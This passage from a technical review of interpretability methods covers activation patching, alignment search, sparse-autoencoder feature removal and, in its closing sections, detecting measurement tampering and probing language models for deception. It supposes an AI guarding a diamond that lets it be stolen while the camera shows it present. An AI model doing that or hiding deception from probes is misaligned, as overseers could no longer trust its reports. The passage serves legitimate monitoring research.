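No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, while the two erasure methods came last in nearly every layer. AlterRep used the same probes as INLP, so the difference between their results must come from how they used the probes' directions.

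The erasure methods may have scored low on completeness partly because of how Canby and colleagues measured it. They never trained their validation probes on erased activations. Suppose an erasure was perfect, so the activations were the same for singular and plural subjects, but the probe gave "singular" a probability of 95% every time. Nobody could learn the subject's number from this answer, but completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. Canby and colleagues accept that this mismatch between the probes' training data and erased activations may explain the result, but they blame it on erasure itself, because no English sentence has a subject without a number. BERT's later layers have never processed such activations either, which is a good reason to prefer replacement but not evidence that the erasure methods left information behind.

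BERT's verb predictions provide stronger evidence for replacement. Before any edit, BERT ranked the right verb above the wrong one in 98.62% of the test sentences. When AlterRep changed the subject's number (singular or plural) in the last layer, BERT ranked the wrong verb higher nearly every time in most settings. General damage would have reduced its accuracy to about 50%. However, the last layer's activations directly determine which word BERT predicts, so the subject's number and the verb's form may be the same piece of information there.

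### Swapping part of one run into another

An interchange intervention, or activation patching, takes the new value from a second input, so it doesn't need a probe to construct one. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then rerun it on the base input, overwriting part of the activations with the corresponding part from the source run.

Suppose the base is a photo of a cow on grass and the source is a photo of a camel on sand. Suppose also that one part of the activations encodes the animal and another part encodes the background. The two rival classifiers should then respond differently:

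| Part copied from the source | What the activations now encode | Classifier that uses the animal | Classifier that uses the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Animal | Camel on grass | Camel | Cow |
| Background | Cow on sand | Cow | Camel |
| Both | Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |

Both photos are ordinary, and the classifiers agree on them. The cues conflict only inside the network, so the test doesn't require an edited photo of a cow on a beach. When a classifier uses both cues, recording its scores as well as its answers helps. The one that gave 3 points for the animal and 2 for the background would still answer "cow" after the background was swapped, but its score would fall from 5 to 1.

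It is hard to find which part of the activations encodes the animal. If the part that researchers copy also encodes some of the background, the swap will test the animal and the background together.

### Comparing a network with a small causal model

Researchers can make the predictions in such a table more systematic by writing their hypothesis as a small causal model, which consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious causal model first works out whether each pair matches, which gives two intermediate variables, and then compares the two results. The test has five steps:

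1. Align each variable in the causal model with a part of the network.
2. Choose a base input, a source input and a variable to swap.
3. In the causal model, copy the variable's value from source to base and note the answer.
4. In the network, copy the aligned part of the activations and note the answer.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and calculate how often the two answers agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network's answer matches the causal model's after the same variable is replaced in both. Suppose the correct answer is "true" when two pairs of shapes both match or both don't. The base input has a triangle and a triangle, then a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle. Copying the variable for the first pair from the source into the base gives two pairs that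 don't match, so the causal model now answers "true". If the network works the same way, its answer should also change to "true".

A score of 100% means the causal model correctly predicts the network's answer after every swap in the test. Lower scores should be compared with the score expected by chance. Suppose we hypothesize that the animal determines the cow and camel classifier's answer, but the classifier actually uses only the background. Copying the part that encodes the animal would never change its answer. If the base and source are random photos, half of them of cows, that answer would match the source animal half of the time, so a score of 50% would be no evidence for the hypothesis.

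### Learning where a concept is

Early work aligned each variable with its own group of neurons, but networks often spread a concept over neurons that also encode other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It has two neurons:

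- n₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- n₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if n₁ + n₂ is greater than 1.8, and its answers are always correct. With a base of (0, 1) and a source of (1, 1), copying the value of x₁ from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". But copying n₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". The network encodes x₁ separately from x₂, but not in a single neuron. Rotating the pair (n₁, n₂) by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂. Replacing x₁ with its source value and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer changes to "true", as predicted.

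Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns the rotation. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps have the effects that the causal model predicts. If the concept takes up a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

so only the part of the activations along v changes. In this version, researchers have to decide in advance how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an extension that learns this number too.

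Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs and found an alignment with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They also reached 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. The causal model for this task had an intermediate variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the aligned part of the activations into one piece for each word, so the language model had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. In the first network, they could not split the variables for the pairs into the individual shapes. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the aligned part encodes the concept itself or only the information needed to compute it.

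### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

A search for any direction that has the right effect may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

- h = (x, 0, x)
- y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit does the work. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Here is what happens with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

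| Direction swapped | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap seems as successful as the one before it. But it works by using the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to switch on the second unit, which never happens when the network runs normally.

They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences about two people. In one of them, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is "Mary", and earlier research had traced how the model uses the order of the two names to choose it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes this order in two places. One was the residual stream, a running total to which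 every layer adds its output. The other was a single block of neurons that had seemed to contribute little to the task. They swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a drop of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
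|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that later steps ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream passed every check. The direction in the block lost most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output was removed, and swapping the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues call the block's apparent role an interpretability illusion. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

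Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information, and argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they remove from the third unit's direction the part that cannot affect the output. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

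However, this result depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Rescaling therefore removes the problem in this calculation, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the problem worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a network with one output has only one direction left once everything irrelevant is removed. So this small network can't show whether the test works.

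The two groups also disagree about whether the search in GPT-2's block found anything. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2% a failure, since the method has reached about 85% in other work. They add that the drop in preference can mislead. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, that would count as a drop of about 50%. But GPT-2 Small typically preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, so losing nearly half of that preference (on a logarithmic scale) is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal, and that three parts with this effect would together change the answer.

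Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against another of the experiments, in which Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may not encode anything general.

The result with random weights is hard to explain as a discovery about the network, because random weights have learned nothing. Swapping the whole block is a useful check, although it can miss two real effects that cancel out within the block. Makelov and colleagues doubt that such cancellation explains most cases. In an image classifier, a dormant pathway could make the background seem to matter even though no ordinary photo would activate that pathway.

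### Alignments that fit any hypothesis

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, so it in effect assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if alignments can be arbitrarily complex.

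Roughly speaking, a sufficiently flexible alignment can itself perform the computation that a hypothesis attributes to the classifier. Suppose we test the hypothesis that a classifier uses the animal when it actually uses only the background. An alignment could identify each photo from its activations, look up which animal the photo shows, and after every swap produce activations that lead to the answer the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis would then score 100%.

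Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the assumption of linearity, there is no principled way to balance an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. Restricting alignments to rotations is also risky, since nonlinear edits were more reliable in the first nine layers of BERT. Wu and colleagues recommend testing alignments on examples not used to fit them. This should reveal when an alignment has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't determine how complex an alignment should be allowed to be.

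### Activations that no input produces

Edits can also put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce activations that diverge from natural ones. The small three-unit network is a clear case, because its second unit is 0 for every input, yet the misleading swap sets it to 2. AlterRep with α = 4 moves activations to four times their original distance from the probe's boundary, which may be farther than the activations of any real sentence.

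Interchange interventions copy activations from real photos, but they can still combine them in ways the network never encountered in training. For example, if every cow in the training data stood on grass and every camel on sand, activations that encode a camel on grass would be new to the network. Its answer might then be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary photos.

Rejecting every edit that produces unnatural activations would be too strict, because any test that puts two cues in conflict needs an unusual combination, such as a cat with elephant skin. Unusual values are harmless in directions that later layers ignore, but they are a problem when they change the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use, as in the dormant pathway.

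### A cue that spreads through the network

In an image classifier, researchers can choose which activations to swap by their position in the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used this approach to test how long the influence of a background stays in its original place. They tested two kinds of network on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object predict the type of car. The method has four steps:

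1. Run the classifier on a photo, such as one of a waterbird on water.
2. Run it on a matched photo with the same bird but without the water.
3. At one layer, copy the activations at the background's positions from the second run into the first.
4. Continue the first run and see how much of the background's influence has gone.

Let s be the score for the original answer, s_removed the score for the matched photo, and s_swap the score after the swap. Wang and Lu call the following ratio withdrawability:

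W = (s − s_swap) / (s − s_removed)

If the "waterbird" score is 8 with the water and 3 without it, a swap that lowers the score to 3.5 has a withdrawability of 0.9. A swap that lowers it only to 7.5 has a withdrawability of 0.1. When W falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers, Wang and Lu say that the cue is locked in. The table shows how often this happened and how far through the network it began:

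| Dataset | Network | Cases with lock-in | Median starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 90.8% | 61% of the way |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 89.4% | 62% |

Wang and Lu kept only cases in which removing the cue from the photo clearly lowered the score, so these percentages don't estimate how often classifiers rely on a shortcut. In 80–88% of cases, the difference between the two runs began to spread to other positions before withdrawability collapsed.

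The result is less surprising than the wording of the paper's subtitle, that image classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed. The cue was in the photo throughout the first run, and earlier layers had already passed the information elsewhere by the time the researchers overwrote its original positions. Wang and Lu acknowledge this and conclude only that the original positions no longer control the cue's influence. In some networks, lock-in is inevitable. If a vision transformer takes its answer from a global token, a set of activations that doesn't belong to any place in the image, swapping the activations at the image positions after the last layer can't change the answer.

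The result still shows that interchange interventions can mislead. A researcher who swapped the background's positions late in the network would see little change and might conclude that the classifier ignored the background, even though an earlier swap would have shown that the classifier used it.

Wang and Lu turned the swap into a correction called Evidence Reset. It chooses a layer for each photo, preferably before lock-in, and replaces the activations at the cue's positions with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over the two networks, was 93.8%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training, 89.8% with last-layer retraining, and 91.4% when the correction used the same layer for every photo.

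They also measured how far the predictions remained from those for the photo without the cue, where 0 means no influence is left. Last-layer retraining scored 0.61 and Evidence Reset 0.14. This measure favours Evidence Reset, which was explicitly trained to move its predictions towards those for the photo without the cue. But the 0.61 is further evidence that a classifier can do much better on its worst group and still rely on the background. Evidence Reset also needs a mask marking where the cue is, so it can only correct for a shortcut that somebody has already found.

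## Can two classifiers that agree on every available input be told apart?

Most of the tests so far need inputs on which the intended concept and the proxy disagree. A dataset has no such inputs if every cow in it stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would then both label every photo correctly, so researchers would have no mistakes to compare. A probe can't separate the two cues, because "cow" and "grass" apply to exactly the same photos. An interchange intervention would work on these photos, but only if researchers already knew which part of the activations encodes the animal.

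In 2024, Samuel Marks, who studies the inner workings of language models, turned this situation into a research problem called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. It has three ingredients:

- a description of the task in words, such as "decide whether the photo shows a cow or a camel"
- two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, one of which does roughly this task while the other does a related one
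- ambiguous data, on which C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x

The goal is to find which classifier would be more accurate on all the inputs the description covers. Researchers may examine the activations and use other unlabelled data, such as the text a language model was trained on, but not labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree.

In the hard version of the problem, researchers have no task inputs outside the ambiguous data. In the relaxed version, they also have inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct labels for them. The relaxed version is difficult only when people don't know the right answer. It would be trivial for cows and camels, since anyone could label a photo of a cow on a beach.

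The problem is an extreme case of what Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour's team found examples in image recognition, medicine and language processing, including networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The team could expose the differences with specially chosen test inputs, which are not available in Marks's problem.

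### True statements and believed statements

Marks's main example is a classifier that judges whether statements are true. People have to supply the training labels, so the training data contain only statements that people can judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France". One classifier might learn to output the language model's best guess about whether a statement is true, while another might learn to predict what a smart person would conclude. The two would agree on every training statement.

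The two classifiers could disagree about a claim that no input makes a certain long program produce a harmful output, if the model understood the program better than any person did. A reliable classifier would be most useful for such claims, but nobody can label them.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about language models trained on human feedback. If the people giving feedback can judge only easy cases, whether behaviour is good and whether they approve of it predict the feedback equally well. The paper argues that an unintended cue is a problem because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the label. Nearly all earlier remedies for shortcuts need labelled data in which the cue predicts the label less well than the intended concept does, so they can't help when both predict it perfectly.

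### Splitting activations into features

The same paper introduces a method called SHIFT, which lets a person look through the features a classifier relies on and remove those that seem irrelevant to the task. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few parts:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the network. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on this input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. Training minimises

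‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the sum without the error. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features are inactive on any given input.

Suppose the activations at one word of a biography consist of 2.1 times a feature for nursing and 0.8 times a feature for female names, plus b and a small error. Subtracting 0.8 times the direction of the female-names feature then removes it without changing the nursing feature.

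Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model that represents each word or word fragment with 512 numbers. Their sparse autoencoders had 64 times as many features, or 32,768, for each place in the network. They trained the autoencoders on about two billion tokens of general text. Unlike probes, which need a label for each concept, the autoencoders needed no labels for gender, profession or anything else, so the method follows the rules of the hard version.

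The features are also much easier to interpret than single neurons. Raters from a group of machine learning researchers gave the features that mattered most in the experiment below an interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. But the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a shortcut represented in that part would not have a readable feature.

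### Measuring how much each feature matters

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so SHIFT needs a measure of reliance. It uses the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here m is a number calculated from the network's output, a is a feature's activation on input x, and a′ is its activation on another input. For example, m could be how much higher a language model scores "are" than "is" after "The teacher", and a′ could be the feature's activation after "The teachers".

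A biography has no natural partner of this kind, so Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero instead. They used the classifier's loss on the correct label as m, so a large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature.

Switching off tens of thousands of features one at a time would be slow. A quicker estimate multiplies the change in the feature by the slope of m:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

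When a′ is zero, one forward pass and one backward pass give estimates for every feature at once. These estimates can be far too low if the classifier is very confident, because the loss is then nearly flat, as in gradient starvation. If a single feature determines the margin and equals 4, the estimated effect of switching it off is 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. The true effect is 0.675, because the classifier would be guessing without that feature.

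Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope at ten points between the new value and the old one. In this example, that gives 0.77, which is a little too high but much closer.

### Professors, nurses and 67 features

SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The ambiguous data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The balanced data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The evaluation and some comparison methods used the balanced data, but SHIFT did not.

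First, they turned Pythia-70M into a classifier. They averaged its activations over each biography and trained a linear layer on the averages, using the ambiguous data and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Then they applied SHIFT:

1. Estimate every feature's indirect effect on the ambiguous data and keep the features above a threshold. This left 67.
2. Inspect each of these features by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the language model more or less likely to predict. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, nearly all because they concerned gender.
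3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the linear layer on the same ambiguous data with those features still switched off.

One removed feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". A retained feature was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

The table shows the results on balanced data. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

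| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After most of the information about gender was removed and the classifier was retrained, it was as accurate on average as one trained on balanced data, though still about three points less accurate on the worst group. Gender was still a perfect proxy in the retraining data, but the classifier didn't go back to relying on it because most of that information was gone.

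The human judgements were about as useful as access to the balanced data. For comparison, Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. Average accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with the human judgements, but the worst group scored only 62.9%. When they removed 55 neurons chosen in a similar way, average accuracy was 75.5%. They had also planned to have people inspect neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

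A much simpler method also did well. It describes each biography only by how similar its activations are to those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a linear classifier on the similarities. This gave 83.3% accuracy on profession and 67.7% on the worst group. The keywords specify the intended concept, so the method doesn't require finding the shortcut. The similarities can still leak information about gender, as the scores in a concept bottleneck can, and 60.1% of this classifier's answers matched gender.

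The experiment differs from Marks's problem in that it examined a single classifier instead of comparing two. Marks thinks the task is harder without a good classifier for comparison. With two classifiers, the proposed rule is to prefer the one that relies on fewer suspicious features.

Counting gender features seems too crude, because one strong feature could matter more than twenty weak ones. Adding up their effects on each classifier would be a better summary. Measuring these effects is essential if both classifiers are linear layers on top of the same language model, because the model's features are then equally active for both, and the classifiers differ only in how much they use each feature.

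### Replacing the person who reads the features

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model instead. They gave it the five texts that most activated each feature and the five words the feature most promoted, and had it rate how closely the feature was related to each concept from 0 to 4. They used 60 hand-labelled examples to improve the instructions. Agreement with the human labels was then only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss features that were related to a concept.

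The judge affected the final result less than these figures might suggest. Sparse autoencoders that did well when the judge filtered the features also tended to do well without the filter (correlation 0.81).

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, dropped the judge and made the task part of a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, under the name spurious correlation removal. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

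S = (A_removed − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

All three accuracies measure how well a classifier predicts the intended concept on balanced data. The three classifiers are the one with features removed, the original, and one trained on the intended concept. In the original SHIFT experiment, removing features without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The benchmark has eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the proxy. The other four are pairs of product types in Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, with the review's sentiment as the proxy.

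The benchmark chooses which features to remove using a probe trained to predict the proxy. The original problem doesn't allow this, because the gender and profession labels are identical in the ambiguous data. A high score therefore shows that a sparse autoencoder has separate features for the two concepts, but not that a person or a language model could identify the proxy without being told what it was.

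For most of the designs tested, removing a fixed number of features worked less well when the sparse autoencoder had more features, which is a difficulty for SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so that removing 20 leaves others behind. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was an exception. It usually improved as the autoencoder grew on the larger of two language models, although it was slightly worse at reconstructing activations.

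A feature can also have gaps that its label doesn't suggest. A feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them but not the rest, because more specific features respond to those words instead. Similarly, removing a feature labelled "female names" could leave a few names unaffected.

A readable feature doesn't always mean that the network has learned the concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with random weights. Another language model could describe these features and predict their activity almost as well as it could for features from the trained model, but the random model's features were much worse for removing shortcuts. The researchers warn that scores from such different models are hard to compare, but the result is still a good reason to check a feature's effect as well as its label.

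### SHIFT on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biographies experiment on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso. The figures are again for balanced data:

| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
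|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, removal only | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, removal only | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Keyword similarities | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

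Without retraining, SHIFT achieved 0.13 of the possible improvement on the smaller Gemma model and 0.25 on the larger one, compared with 0.86 on Pythia-70M. Leftover gender information doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the gender scores after removal were only 51.6% and 52.8%.

A more likely explanation is that the linear layer had been fitted to inputs that included the missing features. Suppose it outputs "nurse" when the total score is above 2, and female nurses got 3 points from gender features and 1.5 from profession features. Without the gender features, they score only 1.5, so the classifier labels them professors. Retraining can fix this by adjusting the threshold and the weights. After retraining, both methods did about as well as training on balanced data.

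The keyword method's results weaken the case that careful inspection was necessary. On the larger Gemma model, the method matched the best worst-group score in the table without anyone looking at the features. The biographies are therefore a fairly easy test for large models, at least when someone can list words associated with the intended concept.

CircuitLasso has the advantage of speed. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading features. Instead of estimating the effect of switching features off, it trains a sparse linear classifier to predict the label from the features at one layer:

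minimise loss(y, A·z) + λ Σ |Aᵢ|

Here z is the list of feature activations and A the list of weights. People then inspect the features with the largest weights.

CircuitLasso is less suitable for Marks's original question because it trains a new classifier. Its weights show which features the new classifier uses, not which ones an existing classifier relied on. For two classifiers that gave the same answers on the ambiguous data, it would receive the same features and labels and so produce the same weights.

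### Did the feature labels depend on outside data?

One objection to the original experiment is that it was easier than the hard version is meant to be, and closer to the relaxed version. Marks and colleagues interpreted the features using general text, which surely includes male nurses and female professors. Such text can show whether a feature responds to gender or profession, even though it has no labels for the task.

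Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature active only on female pronouns would be easy to recognise in biographies of female nurses. Those biographies couldn't rule out that the feature is active only on female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks considers that an odd hypothesis. Marks accepts that ruling out such alternatives might be harder with larger models and subtler behaviour.

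The reply is plausible for this dataset because gender and profession usually appear in different words. A biography of a female nurse contains both "she" and "hospital", and a feature can respond to only one of them. The cues in the photos of cows on grass are also in different places. The reply would be less convincing for two concepts that always applied to the same words.

It also concerns only the labels. The sparse autoencoders were trained on general text, where gender and profession vary more freely, which may have helped them learn separate features. Researchers could test both parts of the reply by asking people to label the 67 features using only the ambiguous biographies, and then training new sparse autoencoders on those biographies alone.

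### When the proxy looks like the concept

Marks expects the method to fail to distinguish a classifier for true statements from one for believed statements, even if sparse autoencoders captured everything in the network. One classifier might rely on a feature for "true" and the other on a feature for "true according to smart humans". People interpret features by looking at what activates them, and any statement people could judge would activate both features or neither, so telling the features apart could be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

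General text would help less here than it did with the biographies. It describes many male nurses, but people wrote it, so it can't include examples labelled as true that no person can recognise as true.

But a classifier that predicts human opinion might be detectable in other ways. If a feature for the intelligence of the person asking affected its output, that would be suspicious, because the truth doesn't depend on who asks. Marks also suggests interpreting a feature by which features influence it and which ones it influences. Marks and colleagues mapped such connections automatically for thousands of behaviours, but they describe evaluating the maps as an open problem.

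The Fermat test from number theory illustrates how a proxy can produce no suspicious results. It checks whether a number n is prime by dividing a^(n−1) by n, where a is another number that shares no factor with n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. For most other numbers, some choice of a gives a different remainder.

One classifier answers "prime" for a number n if aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for every a from 1 to n − 1 that shares no factor greater than 1 with n. It makes no mistakes from 2 to 560. Its first error is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17 but passes the test for every such a because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561, all divide 560.

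Looking inside this classifier would not reveal a separate feature for numbers like 561, because it handles them exactly as it handles primes. A mathematician could still recognise the Fermat test and know its exceptions, but that requires understanding the whole rule and where it fails, which is much harder than finding a few suspicious features.

### Cameras and diamonds

Marks is more hopeful about a problem called measurement tampering. Suppose a company wants an AI system to guard a diamond in a vault, and uses a camera to check whether the diamond is still there. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is in the vault, and another predicts whether the camera will show it there. They agree as long as the camera is accurate. If the system selects actions using the second classifier, it might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

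According to Marks, the second classifier has to take the camera into account on every input, but the first does not need to. This should make the difference easier to find here. Researchers would only have to check whether a classifier's answer depended on features for cameras, rather than distinguish two kinds of truth.

In practice, the two classifiers may be harder to tell apart. If the input includes the camera's picture, a good classifier will probably use it as evidence about the diamond. Both classifiers would then rely on camera features, and researchers would have to judge whether one relied on them too much. It might be better to compare how the classifiers respond to features that represent tampering. Evidence that somebody had covered the camera should make a good classifier less confident in the picture. But if the ambiguous data never includes such evidence, those features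 may have no measurable effect there.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already built a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering. It uses the relaxed version of the problem, with trusted examples whose measurements are accurate and unlabelled examples whose measurements may not be. Marks proposed the benchmark as a test for interpretability tools and said it would be worrying if they failed. The later SHIFT experiments by Karvonen and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues used biographies and product reviews instead, so they don't test whether tampering is easier to find.

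Even if a tool found that the classifier relied on cameras, other people might not be convinced. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from inside an AI system has to rest at least partly on its behaviour to be persuasive. Evidence from the activations could be enough if it also predicted what the system did. The biographies experiment meets this standard because the balanced data confirmed that the original classifier followed gender.

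Researchers could run a similar check on the vault by putting a picture in front of the camera, removing the diamond and seeing which classifier detected that it was gone. This would break the rules of Marks's problem by creating a labelled disagreement, but they would have learned from the camera features which disagreement to create. They could also find a disagreement about a statement that no person can judge, but they still might not know which classifier was right.

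## Do probes trained to detect deception respond to deception?

If a language model hides what it knows, its answers may give no sign of it. Several research groups have therefore trained probes to detect deception from a model's activations. Here the probe is the classifier and deception is the intended concept. The language model does not necessarily use the information that the probe reads. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the features behind a toxicity probe's score, and the score fell but the model's next word stayed the same. For monitoring, the important question is whether the probe's output depends on deception or on something that accompanied deception in its training data.

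### Training on pretended lies

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced an influential method in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Take a factual statement, such as one about blue whales being the largest mammals.
2. Insert it as the model's answer after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world".
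3. Insert it again after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
4. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the answer except the last five, which often settle whether the statement is true.
5. Train a linear probe to tell which instruction came before the answer.

To check a new answer, researchers run the probe on its tokens and average the results.

The researchers supply the answers in this procedure, so the model never chooses to lie. Both classes contain the same statements, so the probe can't use the topic or wording of the answer. But the instructions differ in more than intent. One contains the word "deceptive" and asks the model to play an unusual role. A true statement after that instruction also fails to follow it. The probe could use any of these differences.

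Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

### How much the instruction matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, statements, layer and choice of tokens. They compared the probes by AUC, which here measures how often a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

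The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

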